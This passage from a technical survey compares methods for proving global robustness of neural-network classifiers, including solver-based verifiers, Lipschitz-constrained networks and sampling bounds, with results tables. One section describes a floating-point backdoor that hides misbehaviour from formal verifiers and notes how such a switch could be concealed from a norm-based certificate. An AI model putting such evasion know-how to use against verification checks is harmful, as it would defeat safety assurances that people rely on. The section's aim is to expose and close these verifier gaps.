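Athavale and colleagues prove that TwoSafe is sound, including after any number of splits. The proof assistant Isabelle has checked the core of the proof, which covers the mathematical method but not the program's floating-point arithmetic. If TwoSafe reaches its time limit with parts still unresolved, it returns "unknown".

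### What TwoSafe proved

Athavale and colleagues tested TwoSafe with a limit of two hours per problem and 32 GB of memory. They used a tiny network trained on law-school data, a particle classifier for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, an ACAS Xu network and the activity-recognition network, all with normalised inputs. The table gives selected results.

| Network | ε | τ | Asymmetric form | Symmetric form |
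|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle classifier (16 inputs, 80 ReLUs) | 0.001 | 0.7 | Timeout | Timeout |
| | 0.001 | 0.8 | Timeout | Proved, 58 s |
| | 0.001 | 0.9 | Proved, 0.7 s | Proved, 38 s |
| | 0.001 | 0.99 | Proved, 2.4 s | Proved, 5.4 s |
| ACAS Xu (5 inputs, 300 ReLUs) | 0.001 | 0.6 | Timeout | Proved, 6,914 s |
| | 0.001 | 0.7 | Proved, 6,742 s | Proved, 6,355 s |
| | 0.001 | 0.99 | Proved, 182 s | Proved, 146 s |
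| Activity recognition (561 inputs, 500 ReLUs) | 0.001 | 0.6 | Proved, 1.4 s | Proved, 11 s |
| | 0.01 | 0.7 | Out of memory | Timeout |
| | 0.01 | 0.8 | Timeout | Timeout |
| | 0.01 | 0.9 | Timeout | Proved, 11 s |
| | 0.01 | 0.99 | Proved, 2.5 s | Proved, 7.2 s |

The baseline was the 2024 solver-based verifier by Athavale and colleagues. Both tools verified the law-school network, which has only seven hidden neurons, in about two seconds. The baseline ran out of memory every time on the activity-recognition network, and it either timed out or reported false counterexamples on the particle classifier.

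The symmetric form isn't always faster to prove. For the particle classifier at τ = 0.9, the symmetric proof took 38 seconds and the asymmetric proof took 0.7 seconds. An asymmetric proof also establishes the symmetric form, so it can be worth trying the asymmetric form first.

The ACAS Xu result covers a box that makes up only about 0.02% of the input space. The two angles take every possible value, but the distance spans about 8% of its usual range and each speed 5%. The box contains encounters in which the intruder is far away and very slow while the other aircraft flies near its top speed. An ε of 0.001 corresponds to about 60 feet of distance or a third of a degree. Even on this small box, the symmetric proof took 2,838 splits at τ = 0.99 and 168,798 at τ = 0.6. The ACAS Xu proofs may be vacuous, in which case those splits showed only that the network is never that confident in the box.

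The results for the activity-recognition network cover its entire normalised input domain, and TwoSafe needed no splits in any proof. But Kern and colleagues had trained this network with L1 regularisation, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights and so pushes many of them towards 0. Athavale and colleagues note that this helps with other verification problems too. A network with 500 ReLUs trained without it could be much harder to verify. The particle classifier has only 80 ReLUs, but TwoSafe failed on it at τ = 0.7 and ε = 0.001, although it handled the same ε in seconds on the larger activity-recognition network.

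### SABRE: splitting on whether a neuron rises or falls

SABRE (Fukuda et al., 2026) adds branch and bound to RaVeN. It checks (ε, δ)-global robustness for one output at a time. If RaVeN can't settle a problem, SABRE picks a neuron and splits the problem into two cases, one where the neuron's input rises from one run to the other and one where it falls. Earlier tools such as RABBit split on whether a ReLU is active in a single run.

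Once the sign is known, the two lines that enclosed both triangles are no longer necessary. If Δv ≥ 0, then 0 ≤ Δz ≤ Δv, and if Δv ≤ 0, then Δv ≤ Δz ≤ 0. In the toy network with ε = 0.1, one such split on the second neuron gives the exact answer. If x₁ − x₂ rises, the score changes by at most

Δx₁ + Δx₂ + (Δx₁ − Δx₂) = 2Δx₁ ≤ 0.2

and if x₁ − x₂ falls, by at most Δx₁ + Δx₂ ≤ 0.2. The bound drops from 0.3 to 0.2.

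Each case becomes a linear program that contains the relaxed ReLUs of both runs, the bounds on the differences, and the signs fixed so far. SABRE runs the network on any apparent counterexample to check whether it is real, and splits again if it isn't.

Trying every possible split would mean solving two linear programs per neuron. Fukuda and colleagues instead estimate the benefit of a split from the dual problem. The dual gives each constraint a multiplier, and any valid choice of multipliers yields a sound bound on the output difference. One pass from the output back to the inputs computes all the multipliers. The resulting bound is a sum of per-neuron terms, and splitting a neuron changes the coefficients in its own terms. SABRE recalculates those terms in constant time for each candidate and splits the neuron with the largest estimated improvement.

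### SABRE's results on 817 problems

The test problems use an ACAS Xu network and four image classifiers. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic signs. The table shows how many problems RaVeN solved alone and how many more each form of splitting then solved. The last column gives the better of two variants that split individual ReLUs.

| Network | Neurons | Problems | RaVeN alone | Added by SABRE | Added by splitting individual ReLUs |
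|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 27 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 31 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 |

RaVeN solved 115 of the 817 problems and SABRE solved another 204, leaving 498 (61%) unsolved. The time limits ranged from seven minutes for ACAS Xu to two hours for the hardest CIFAR-10 and GTSRB problems. Choosing neurons at random instead of through the dual added only 116 problems to RaVeN's total, so the selection rule accounts for much of the gain.

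On CIFAR-10, splitting individual ReLUs worked better overall, but its advantage shrank and then reversed as ε grew. At ε = 1/256, the best individual method added 16 problems and SABRE added 5. At 2/256 the counts were 11 and 10, and at 3/256 they were 4 and 8. When the two inputs are very close, the band around Δz is already thin, so fixing a sign removes little of the error. Fukuda and colleagues also note that this network has many more unstable ReLUs than the other image classifiers.

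A separate test searched for the largest ε that each method could prove. On many problems from ACAS Xu and the fully connected MNIST network, only SABRE could prove any ε above 0.

However, these problems are "global" only within small regions. For the image networks, both inputs must lie within 2 to 12 colour steps of one seed image and differ from each other by at most 1 to 3 steps. The largest of these boxes fills at most about 10⁻⁸⁰⁶ of the MNIST input cube. Its radius, 12/256, is similar to the radii in ordinary local checks, and most ReLUs stay stable. In 45 problems with 1,034 ReLUs per run, an average of about 406 of the 2,068 ReLUs in the two runs were unstable. A proof for one such box shows that the network responds smoothly near one image, and covering the whole domain would again take an enormous number of boxes.

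### Why SABRE stays incomplete

Fixing the sign of every difference doesn't make a network linear. For example, a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1 always outputs x, so with ε = 0.1 its output changes by at most 0.1. But when x rises by 0.1, the bounds allow the first ReLU to rise by up to 0.1 and the second to fall by up to 0.1, which would let the output rise by 0.2. The signs of the differences don't capture that the first ReLU changes only while x is positive and the second only while x is negative.

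In this example, the sign of one neuron's difference determines the other's, so after one split SABRE has nothing left to split and could never prove robustness for δ = 0.15. Splitting on whether each ReLU is active in each run would settle the problem immediately, because the output equals x exactly in every case. Fukuda and colleagues accept this incompleteness because hard problems usually have more differences than SABRE can split within the time limit. They propose combining the two kinds of split in future work, but when to switch between them is an open question.

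### How large are the networks now?

Before Athavale and colleagues' work, verifiers for confidence-based global robustness had reached 15 ReLUs, while the interleaved encoding and VHAGaR had handled thousands of neurons for other definitions. Their statement that earlier verifiers were limited to "at most tens of neurons" is therefore true of confidence-based verifiers, but not of global robustness verifiers in general.

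| Tool | What it proves | Largest network reported | Region covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interleaved encoding | An upper limit on δ | 5,824 hidden neurons | Every MNIST image |
| VHAGaR | An interval for the minimal globally robust bound | 2,077 neurons | Every MNIST image |
| TwoSafe | Confidence-based robustness at a given τ | 500 ReLUs, with L1 regularisation | Every normalised input |
| SABRE | (ε, δ)-robustness for one output | 9,518 neurons | A small box around one image |

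SABRE handles the largest network, but over by far the smallest region. TwoSafe handles smaller networks than VHAGaR, but it can cover hundreds of inputs in seconds and doesn't need to fix a perturbation such as a black square.

Local verifiers are tested on much larger networks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list benchmarks that include image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and range up to VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million. Some of the VGG16 problems allow changes to all 150,528 input values. A problem's inclusion doesn't mean that any tool solved it. Melis and colleagues obtained certificates for about 65% of CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 2/255, and no global verifier has a comparable result over all CIFAR-10 images with an ℓ∞ perturbation.

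ACAS Xu appears in both kinds of work. Athavale and colleagues describe it as the competition's most complex fully connected network, but Kaulen and colleagues list it with 13,000 parameters, alongside fully connected image classifiers with up to 1.1 million. It's a small network with a few inputs for local verifiers, but TwoSafe took nearly the full two-hour limit on a fraction of ACAS Xu's input space.

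Athavale and colleagues note that no standard benchmark set exists for global robustness, so each group chooses its own networks, input regions, values of ε and time limits, and compares its tool with the baselines it can run. They tested TwoSafe against their own earlier verifier, while Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE against RaVeN and several variants of their own method. None of the papers behind the four tools in the table runs two of them on the same problem, so a tool may reach a larger neuron count because the network was easier, the region smaller or the property weaker, rather than because its algorithm is better.

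A shared benchmark would have to fix the region as well as the network. In tests by Fukuda and colleagues, an average of 17 of the same 2,068 ReLUs were unstable when an eighth of the inputs could differ between the runs, compared with 406 when all of them could. The number of unstable ReLUs over the stated region would be a more informative measure of size than the number of neurons.

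## Can a network be built to be globally robust?

Solvers that cover every possible image start from a trained network, and none has handled more than a few thousand neurons. In 2021, Leino and colleagues introduced GloRo Nets (short for "globally robust networks"), which are instead trained so that a single fast calculation proves global robustness. The guarantee uses Leino and colleagues' definition, which lets the network output the abstain label ⊥ rather than a class for some inputs.

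### From layer bounds to an abstain label

The construction uses the ℓ2 norm. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a bias can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most the spectral norm ‖W‖, which is the largest singular value of W. The bias cancels when we subtract one output from the other. A ReLU never moves two values farther apart. Two inputs that start a distance d apart are therefore at most ‖W₁‖ · d apart after the first layer, ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖ · d apart after the second, and so on. For a network with k layers, the Lipschitz constant is at most

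‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖Wₖ‖

The last layer computes each score from one row of weights. To bound how fast the gap between scores i and j can change, we therefore replace the last factor with the length of the difference between rows i and j. This gives the bound Lᵢⱼ.

At an input x where class j has the highest score, the network computes one extra score,

s⊥(x) = the largest value of fᵢ(x) + r · Lᵢⱼ over all other classes i

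It answers j if fⱼ(x) is greater than s⊥(x), and ⊥ otherwise.

The proof has two steps. First, suppose the network outputs class j at x, and let y be any input within r of x. At x, class j leads every other class i by more than r · Lᵢⱼ. Moving from x to y shrinks that lead by at most r · Lᵢⱼ, so j still leads at y. The original classifier, without the abstain label, is therefore locally robust at x with radius r.

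Now set r = ε/2 and take two inputs that the network puts in different classes. By the first step, the original classifier is locally robust with radius ε/2 at both. The inputs must therefore be more than ε apart, because otherwise their midpoint would have both classes. So any two inputs within ε of each other get the same class unless at least one gets ⊥, which is the definition of global robustness. The proof covers the whole domain without listing inputs or dividing the domain into regions.

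### The toy network with an abstain label

In the toy network, the first layer has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), so its spectral norm is √2. The "high" score adds the two neurons, which contributes another factor of √2, and the "low" score is always 1.25, so L = √2 · √2 = 2. For ε = 0.1 we set r = 0.05, and the network outputs a class only if the higher score exceeds the other by more than 0.1.

| Input | "High" score | "Low" score | ⊥ score | Answer |
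|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.3) | 1.60 | 1.25 | 1.35 | high |
| (0.63, 0.5) | 1.26 | 1.25 | 1.35 | ⊥ |
| (0.62, 0.5) | 1.24 | 1.25 | 1.34 | ⊥ |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.10 | low |

The network now abstains on the two middle inputs, which violated the naive definition. It abstains wherever the "high" score lies between 1.15 and 1.35, a region covering about 14% of the unit square.

The bound of 2 is exact where both neurons are active, because the score there is 2x₁. At (0.8, 0.3) the lead of 0.35 certifies a radius of 0.175, which is the true distance to the decision boundary at x₁ = 0.625. At (0.2, 0.8) the second neuron is inactive, and the score rises at a rate of at most √2. The global bound certifies a radius of 0.125 there, but the true distance is about 0.177.

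### Why the product is usually loose

The product of the layers' spectral norms is exact only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave the input unchanged, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1. With ten such pairs, the product is more than a million and the true constant is still 1.

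Ordinary training does not prevent this. Leino and colleagues report a standard MNIST classifier with 99.2% accuracy, 96.9% accuracy under attack at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3, and 0% certified accuracy.

GloRo training treats ⊥ as an extra class that is never the correct label, so an ordinary classification loss penalises every input whose lead is too small for the bound. Training can reduce the penalty by widening the lead or by shrinking the product, so it favours weights for which the product is close to the true constant. Leino and colleagues measured how close by searching for inputs where the scores change as fast as possible, which gives a lower limit on the true constant. The lower limit was 83% of the product on MNIST, about 70% on CIFAR-10 and 47% on TinyImageNet. Using it instead of the product would have raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58% to 64%, so using the true constant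 would have added at most about six points.

They also replaced ReLU with MinMax, which takes neurons in pairs and outputs the smaller and the larger value. MinMax only reorders its inputs, while ReLU discards all differences between negative values. The change added several percentage points of certified accuracy.

### Does one global constant lose certifiable points?

A local Lipschitz constant, which covers only the ball around one input, is never larger than the global one, so it can certify more. Leino and colleagues prove that a global constant can still be enough in principle. For any finite set S of inputs that a classifier's local constants certify at radius ε, there is another classifier that gives the same answers on S and certifies all of S at the same radius with a single global constant.

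For two classes, the proof builds this classifier directly. It gives every point in the input space the class of the nearest member of S. Let d(x) be the distance from x to the border between the two classes, and let the score g(x) be d(x)/ε on one side and −d(x)/ε on the other. Moving x changes d(x) by at most the distance moved, and two points x and y on opposite sides of the border are at least d(x) + d(y) apart. So g has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/ε.

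The midpoint argument shows that members of S with different classes are more than 2ε apart. Every point on the border is equally far from two such members, and no other member is closer. All of S is therefore more than ε from the border, so |g| > 1 on S, as the global test requires. For example, if S contains 0 and 1 with different classes and ε = 0.4, the border is at 0.5 and g(1) = 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. The published proof uses ε for the separation between classes, but it needs 2ε, which an earlier lemma supplies.

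This classifier memorises S and gives every new input the label of its nearest neighbour in S. That may work badly on new images, so the theorem doesn't guarantee accuracy on them. Leino and colleagues also acknowledge that training may not find such a network, or that the product may overestimate its constant. The theorem does show that using a global constant doesn't in itself limit the number of certified points.

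### The first results

GloRo Nets certified 62.8% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, with 97.0% standard accuracy. That radius is large enough to turn two pixels from black to white and change a third pixel by 70%. The highest certified share that Leino and colleagues list for an earlier deterministic method is 56.7%. On CIFAR-10, GloRo Nets certified 58.4% of test images at a radius of 36/255, with 77.0% standard accuracy. Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images took 0.4 seconds, compared with more than ten hours for randomized smoothing.

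### Layers that cannot stretch

Many later networks fix the Lipschitz constant of every layer at 1, so the product of the constants is also 1. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of this work. In such a network, the list of scores moves no farther in ℓ2 than the input does. The gap between two scores can change by up to √2 times that distance, because raising one score by t and lowering the other by t moves the list by √2 · t and changes the gap by 2t. The certified radius is the top score's lead over the runner-up divided by √2, so a lead of 0.2 certifies a radius of just over 36/255.

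Most designs use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length. If every layer did only this, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants would be exact. An early method adds a penalty to the training loss that grows with a matrix's distance from orthogonality. This makes the weights only approximately orthogonal, so a layer's constant is not guaranteed to be 1.

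A stricter method trains an unrestricted matrix θ and uses W = exp(θ − θᵀ) as the layer's weights, where exp is the matrix exponential and θᵀ is θ with its rows and columns swapped. W is always orthogonal. For a 2 × 2 matrix, θ − θᵀ has zeros on the diagonal and −t and t off it, and W is a rotation by the angle t, whatever value t takes during training.

A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can still have certificates of little use if its scores barely vary, because the gap between its top two scores is then tiny. Brau and colleagues therefore describe losses that push the correct class's score more than √2 · ε above every other score.

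Convolutions, which slide a small filter of weights over an image, are harder to keep orthogonal. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) proves that, when the image wraps around at its edges, a filter on a single channel preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign.

LipNeXt therefore has no learned filters. Each block multiplies the channels at every pixel by an orthogonal matrix, shifts some channels by one pixel and multiplies by the inverse matrix. It then applies another orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of some channels. None of these steps can move two inputs farther apart.

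Hu and colleagues update the orthogonal matrices directly, multiplying each by a small rotation at every training step. Because the rotations are small, they approximate each one by the first few terms of a series, and they restore exact orthogonality, up to rounding, once per pass through the data. This let them train networks with two billion parameters. They avoid attention layers, whose Lipschitz constant is unbounded.

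### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt with earlier networks of this kind, including BRONet (Lai and colleagues, 2025). "Extra data" means additional training images from a generative model. All radii are ℓ2 distances. A radius of 36/255 allows changing one colour value by 36 steps, or 1,296 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image by one step each.

| Test images | Network | Extra data | Standard accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
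|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | No | 54.3% | 40.2% | 29.1% | 20.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | No | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
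| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | Yes | 61.6% | 49.1% | 37.7% | 27.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | Yes | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |

For ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius. LiResNet is an earlier network from the same group.

| Network | Parameters | Extra data | Radius | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
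|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

These figures also describe global robustness. A network that abstains whenever it can't certify radius r is globally robust at 2r, and its accuracy, with abstentions counted as errors, is the certified accuracy at r. With this rule, the larger LipNeXt network correctly classifies 81.7% of CIFAR-10 test images and is globally robust at 72/255. No solver for global robustness has come close to this on CIFAR-10, although the solvers mostly address the ℓ∞ norm and don't let the network abstain.

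The ℓ2 results are also competitive with local verification. An ℓ2 ball of radius 108/255 around a CIFAR-10 image contains the ℓ∞ box of radius 1.95/255. LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of images at that ℓ2 radius, with 92.7% standard accuracy. The ReLU network of Melis and colleagues certifies about 65% at ℓ∞ radius 2/255, but it has lower standard accuracy and needs a verifier to check each image. LipNeXt certifies a much larger region with one pass through the network, although it was trained on extra data.

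Larger networks have helped, but not consistently. On CIFAR-10 without extra data, increasing LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised standard accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset. A 2022 network called AOL had a higher certified accuracy at that radius, 49.0%, but its standard accuracy was only 71.6%.

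On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt beat a BRONet trained with extra data by only half a point at radius 36/255, with about 23 times as many parameters. Doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters added 0.9 points at radius 36/255 and 1.3 points at radius 1.

### What the guarantee costs in accuracy

Leino and colleagues trained the same architectures with and without the abstain label, which gives the clearest comparison. With the label, standard accuracy fell from 99.0% to 97.0% on MNIST at radius 1.58, and from 85.7% to 77.0% on CIFAR-10 at 36/255. Larger networks and extra data have since more than made up the loss on CIFAR-10, but they would also improve an ordinary network. On ImageNet, standard accuracy drops steeply as the radius grows. Training LipNeXt for radius 1 instead of 36/255 reduced it by 16 points.

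Abstentions further reduce the number of useful answers. Out of 100 ImageNet test photographs, the network trained for 36/255 classifies 57 correctly, but it would abstain on about 16 of these. Of the other 43, some would receive ⊥ and the rest a wrong answer certified as stable. Certified accuracy doesn't distinguish these two outcomes, so anyone who deploys such a network would also need to know how often it is wrong and how often it abstains.

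### Where does the network abstain?

Leino and colleagues write that ideally only points off the data manifold would be labelled ⊥. They don't measure whether this happens, and the construction doesn't enforce it.

The network abstains when its lead is small, which can happen anywhere, and answers when its lead is large, even far from any data. In the classifier built from S = {0, 1}, the score at x = 100 is about 249, so the network answers although the nearest training point is 99 units away. Similarly, the proof guarantees that a noise image and its neighbours won't receive two different classes, but the network may still confidently classify all of them as "truck".

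The network also abstains on many real images. On MNIST, at radius 1.58, 34% of test digits are classified correctly but can't be certified. The ⊥ label therefore means that an input may be close to a decision boundary, not that it is unfamiliar. A system that must reject unfamiliar inputs needs a separate detector.

### The Sliding Door Network

In *Global Robustness Verification Networks*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to make searching the whole input space feasible. Checking a ReLU network one linear region at a time can be infeasible because n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ activation patterns, or combinations of active and inactive neurons.

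The Sliding Door Network has far fewer patterns. It divides the neurons of each layer into groups. The layer multiplies the values of the first all-positive group, the "active door", by a constant (2 in the experiments). It sets the values of the first all-negative group, the "inactive door", to 0 and leaves all other groups unchanged. A layer with m groups has m² + m + 1 patterns, depending on which groups are the doors and whether each door exists. The largest network tested on MNIST had 40 groups in one layer and 30 in the next, which gives about 1.5 million patterns. An ordinary ReLU network with the same 220 neurons could have up to 2²²⁰, or about 10⁶⁶.

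This design lowered accuracy on MNIST by about three points. The four networks reached 95.1% to 95.5%, while ordinary networks of the same size reached 97.8% to 98.3%.

Sun and colleagues' guarantee differs from other global robustness guarantees because they call a network globally robust if its input space contains no adversarial examples, without fixing an ε. In practice, their method flags as suspicious any small island of one class surrounded by another, and any thin protrusion, where a region's class fills only a small share of the ball around it. The user chooses the thresholds for "small" and "thin". A network with a smooth but wrong decision boundary would pass this check.

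The method also isn't a formal proof, because it relies on sampling. It finds which regions touch by running the network on samples near random points on their borders, and it estimates each region's size from samples too. It may therefore miss a contact or get a size wrong.

The sliding doors also make the scores discontinuous. Suppose a group has the values 3 and −0.1, and no earlier group is all positive. The values pass through unchanged. If the second value rises to 0.1, the group becomes the active door and its outputs jump to 6 and 0.2. Such a network generally has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the GloRo test doesn't apply to it.

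Sun and colleagues demonstrated the complete check only on a network with two inputs. They found suspicious regions and concluded that the network was not globally robust. For images, they shrank MNIST digits to 4 × 4 pixels and used the regions to find adversarial examples. The experiments show that fewer activation patterns make a search easier, but no network in them passed the check.

### Does the proof survive rounding?

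The GloRo proof holds for exact real arithmetic, but a deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results to a fixed number of digits. In single precision, computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. In double precision it gives 1. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both formats. Graphics processors may add numbers in an order that varies between runs.

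Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, turned this into an attack. They gave an MNIST classifier an extra neuron that computes such a sum, and used its output to switch the classifier's behaviour. One version had 98.11% accuracy in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. They tested eight verifiers, including DeepPoly, MIPVerify and β-CROWN, on five such networks. All eight missed the backdoor that depends on precision and the hardest of the three that depend on the order of addition.

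The second failure is less alarming in practice, since the hardest order-based backdoor didn't activate in any of the eight environments Szász and colleagues tried. They argue that a verifier should catch it anyway, because it is hard to know every order a machine might use. They also prove that interval arithmetic remains sound for a deployed network if the machine always uses the same order and the verifier matches that order and the machine's precision and rounding rules.

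None of the eight verifiers uses global Lipschitz constants, so the experiments don't directly test GloRo Nets. But the gap exists there too, and we can work out what would close it. Let η be the most that rounding can change any score, for every input and every order of addition. The measured lead at x can then be wrong by up to 2η, and so can the lead at a neighbour y. The first step of the proof still holds if the network answers only when

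fⱼ(x) − fᵢ(x) > r · Lᵢⱼ + 4η  for every other class i

In the toy network, η is less than one millionth in single precision, so the correction hardly matters. Precision matters more in a large network, which adds thousands of terms in every layer. Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which 256 + 1 rounds to 256. Certifying in the same format could make η much larger.

A backdoor could make η large on purpose. The product of spectral norms wouldn't reveal it, because an attacker could store numbers such as 2²⁴ as biases, which don't affect the norms. If the machine always rounds in the same way, the backdoor's switch has the same setting for x and y. The network's answers may then be wrong everywhere, but two nearby inputs still won't receive different classes, apart from ordinary rounding error. If the order of addition varies between runs, the switch can change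 between x and y, and the guarantee fails.

### Checking the certifier itself

The bound on the Lipschitz constant also has to be correct. Leino and colleagues compute spectral norms with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector lines up with the direction of greatest stretch. The estimate approaches the true norm from below, so stopping too early makes the bound too small, and the certificates may be false. They run the method to convergence before certifying, but converging to within a tolerance still doesn't prove that the estimate is an upper bound.

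Tobler and colleagues found the bug that made the GloRo code accept a network with adversarial examples around most test images. They wrote a replacement in Dafny, a language whose compiler checks proofs about the code. Their certifier computes the Lipschitz bounds from the network's weights. Because these global bounds are the same everywhere, it then needs only the list of scores and a radius to check an answer, not the input. They proved that if the certifier accepts the scores v′, then every input v for which the network computes exactly v′ is robust at that radius.

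This rules out programming errors of the kind they found, provided that Dafny itself is correct. But the theorem is about real numbers and assumes the scores are exactly what the mathematical network would compute. A floating-point network usually returns slightly different scores, so the theorem doesn't directly cover it. To extend the theorem to a deployed network, someone would also have to prove a bound on η for the hardware and software that run it.

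## What can random sampling guarantee about the whole domain?

A Lipschitz bound is useful mainly for networks trained to keep it tight, but random sampling works on any network because its guarantee is weaker. Sampling shows that violations are rare among inputs from a stated distribution, with a small, stated chance that the sample was misleading, whereas a verifier proves that no violating pair of inputs exists.

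### Ten thousand inputs without a failure

Suppose we draw 10,000 inputs independently from some distribution, check each one for local robustness, and find no failures. If a share p of all inputs from this distribution actually failed the check, the chance of this result would be

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰

If a fraction p of inputs fail, the chance that 10,000 independent random samples contain no failure is (1 − p)^10,000. This is about 5% for p = 0.0003 and smaller for larger p. So if none of the samples fails, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 inputs fail. (This is statistical confidence, which is unrelated to softmax confidence.) In general, n samples without a failure give a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate.

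The formula doesn't depend on the number of inputs to the network, so the limit is the same for the toy network and for a CIFAR-10 classifier. A cover needs exponentially many balls because it has to reach every part of the domain. Sampling estimates a single proportion, and a region that the distribution almost never produces adds almost nothing to it.

Such a region can still contain violations. For example, the toy network's class flips in a small patch around (0.95, 0.1). If inputs are spread evenly over the unit square, about 3.5% of them lie within 0.1 of the patch, so 10,000 local checks with ε = 0.1 would almost certainly find it. But if real inputs never have x₁ above 0.8, none of their balls reaches the patch, and sampling them would never reveal it, however large the sample.

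### One sample for every threshold

Some inputs always lie near a decision boundary, so a check of plain local robustness will fail on some of them. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, therefore count only confident inputs, as the asymmetric confidence-based definition does. For each input they record its confidence and its distance to the nearest input of a different class. A separate program, which they call an oracle, supplies the distance. Their relaxed definition, in this report's letters, is

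Pr( distance(X) < ε, given conf(X) ≥ τ ) < p

where X comes from the data distribution.

The calculation in the previous section is almost enough for a single pair (ε, τ) chosen in advance. But users want to choose the pair after seeing the results, and choosing the most favorable one would invalidate the calculation. Blohm and colleagues prove a bound that holds for all pairs at once.

Each input can be plotted as a point, with its distance on the horizontal axis and its confidence on the vertical axis. The violations of (ε, τ) are the points in the quarter-plane to the left of ε and at or above τ. If the sample has at least one point in every quarter-plane whose probability is p or more, then any quarter-plane without a sampled point has a probability below p.

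To find how many samples this takes, Blohm and colleagues tighten a standard argument from learning theory:

1. Suppose s samples miss a quarter-plane of probability at least p. A second set of s samples would probably put at least ps/2 points in it.
2. Pool the two sets and split them again at random. The chance that all of these points land in the second half is at most 2^(−ps/2).
3. Quarter-planes can select at most (2s)² different subsets of the 2s pooled points, so the total chance of a miss is at most about (2s)² · 2^(−ps/2).

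If α is the acceptable chance of a miss, the exact condition is

s ≥ (2 / (p ln 2)) · ( ln(1/α) + 2 ln(2s) − ln(1 − e^(−ps/8)) )

The 2 in front of ln(2s) is the VC dimension of the quarter-planes, the largest number of points from which they can select every subset. They can't select every subset of three points, because any quarter-plane that contains the point with the greatest distance and the point with the lowest confidence contains all three. The VC dimension is 2 however many inputs or classes the network has.

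For p = 0.0001 and α = 0.005, the condition requires 989,534 samples. A single pair fixed in advance would need about 53,000, so being able to choose the pair later requires about 19 times as many samples.

The result so far limits the share of all inputs that are both confident and close to another class. To limit the share among confident inputs, Blohm and colleagues divide by the proportion of confident inputs, estimated from the same sample. If at least 1% of inputs reach the threshold τ, the limit becomes 0.0001/0.01, or 1%. They make no such claim for thresholds that too few sampled inputs reach, which avoids the vacuous guarantees possible under the exact definition.

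The sample also gives a radius for each threshold, which is the smallest distance to the decision boundary among the sampled inputs with at least that confidence. For example, if the classifier has scores x and 0, the inputs with confidence of at least τ = 0.75 are those with |x| of at least about 1.10. A sample of 0.5, 1.2 and −2 therefore gives a radius of 1.2. The true safe radius is about 1.10, and inputs with |x| between 1.10 and 1.2 violate the guarantee. A larger sample makes such inputs rarer but doesn't eliminate them.

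### Tests on networks with millions of parameters

Blohm and colleagues tested the method on 40 networks, half of them trained on adversarial examples. They used two oracles: auto_LiRPA, a verifier that proves a radius but may underestimate it, and projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that follows the network's gradient in small steps until the class changes. They drew 31,635 samples for auto_LiRPA, with a limit of 5% on violations among confident inputs, and 989,534 samples for PGD, with a limit of 1%. They checked whether 10,000 unseen test images respected the bounds.

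| Network | Parameters | Oracle | Minutes per run, standard / adversarial training | Runs in which the bounds held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 39,000 | auto_LiRPA | 8 / 8 | 50 of 50 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.7 million | auto_LiRPA | 245 / 246 | 28 of 30 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 39,000 | PGD | 0.2 / 0.3 | 44 of 50 |
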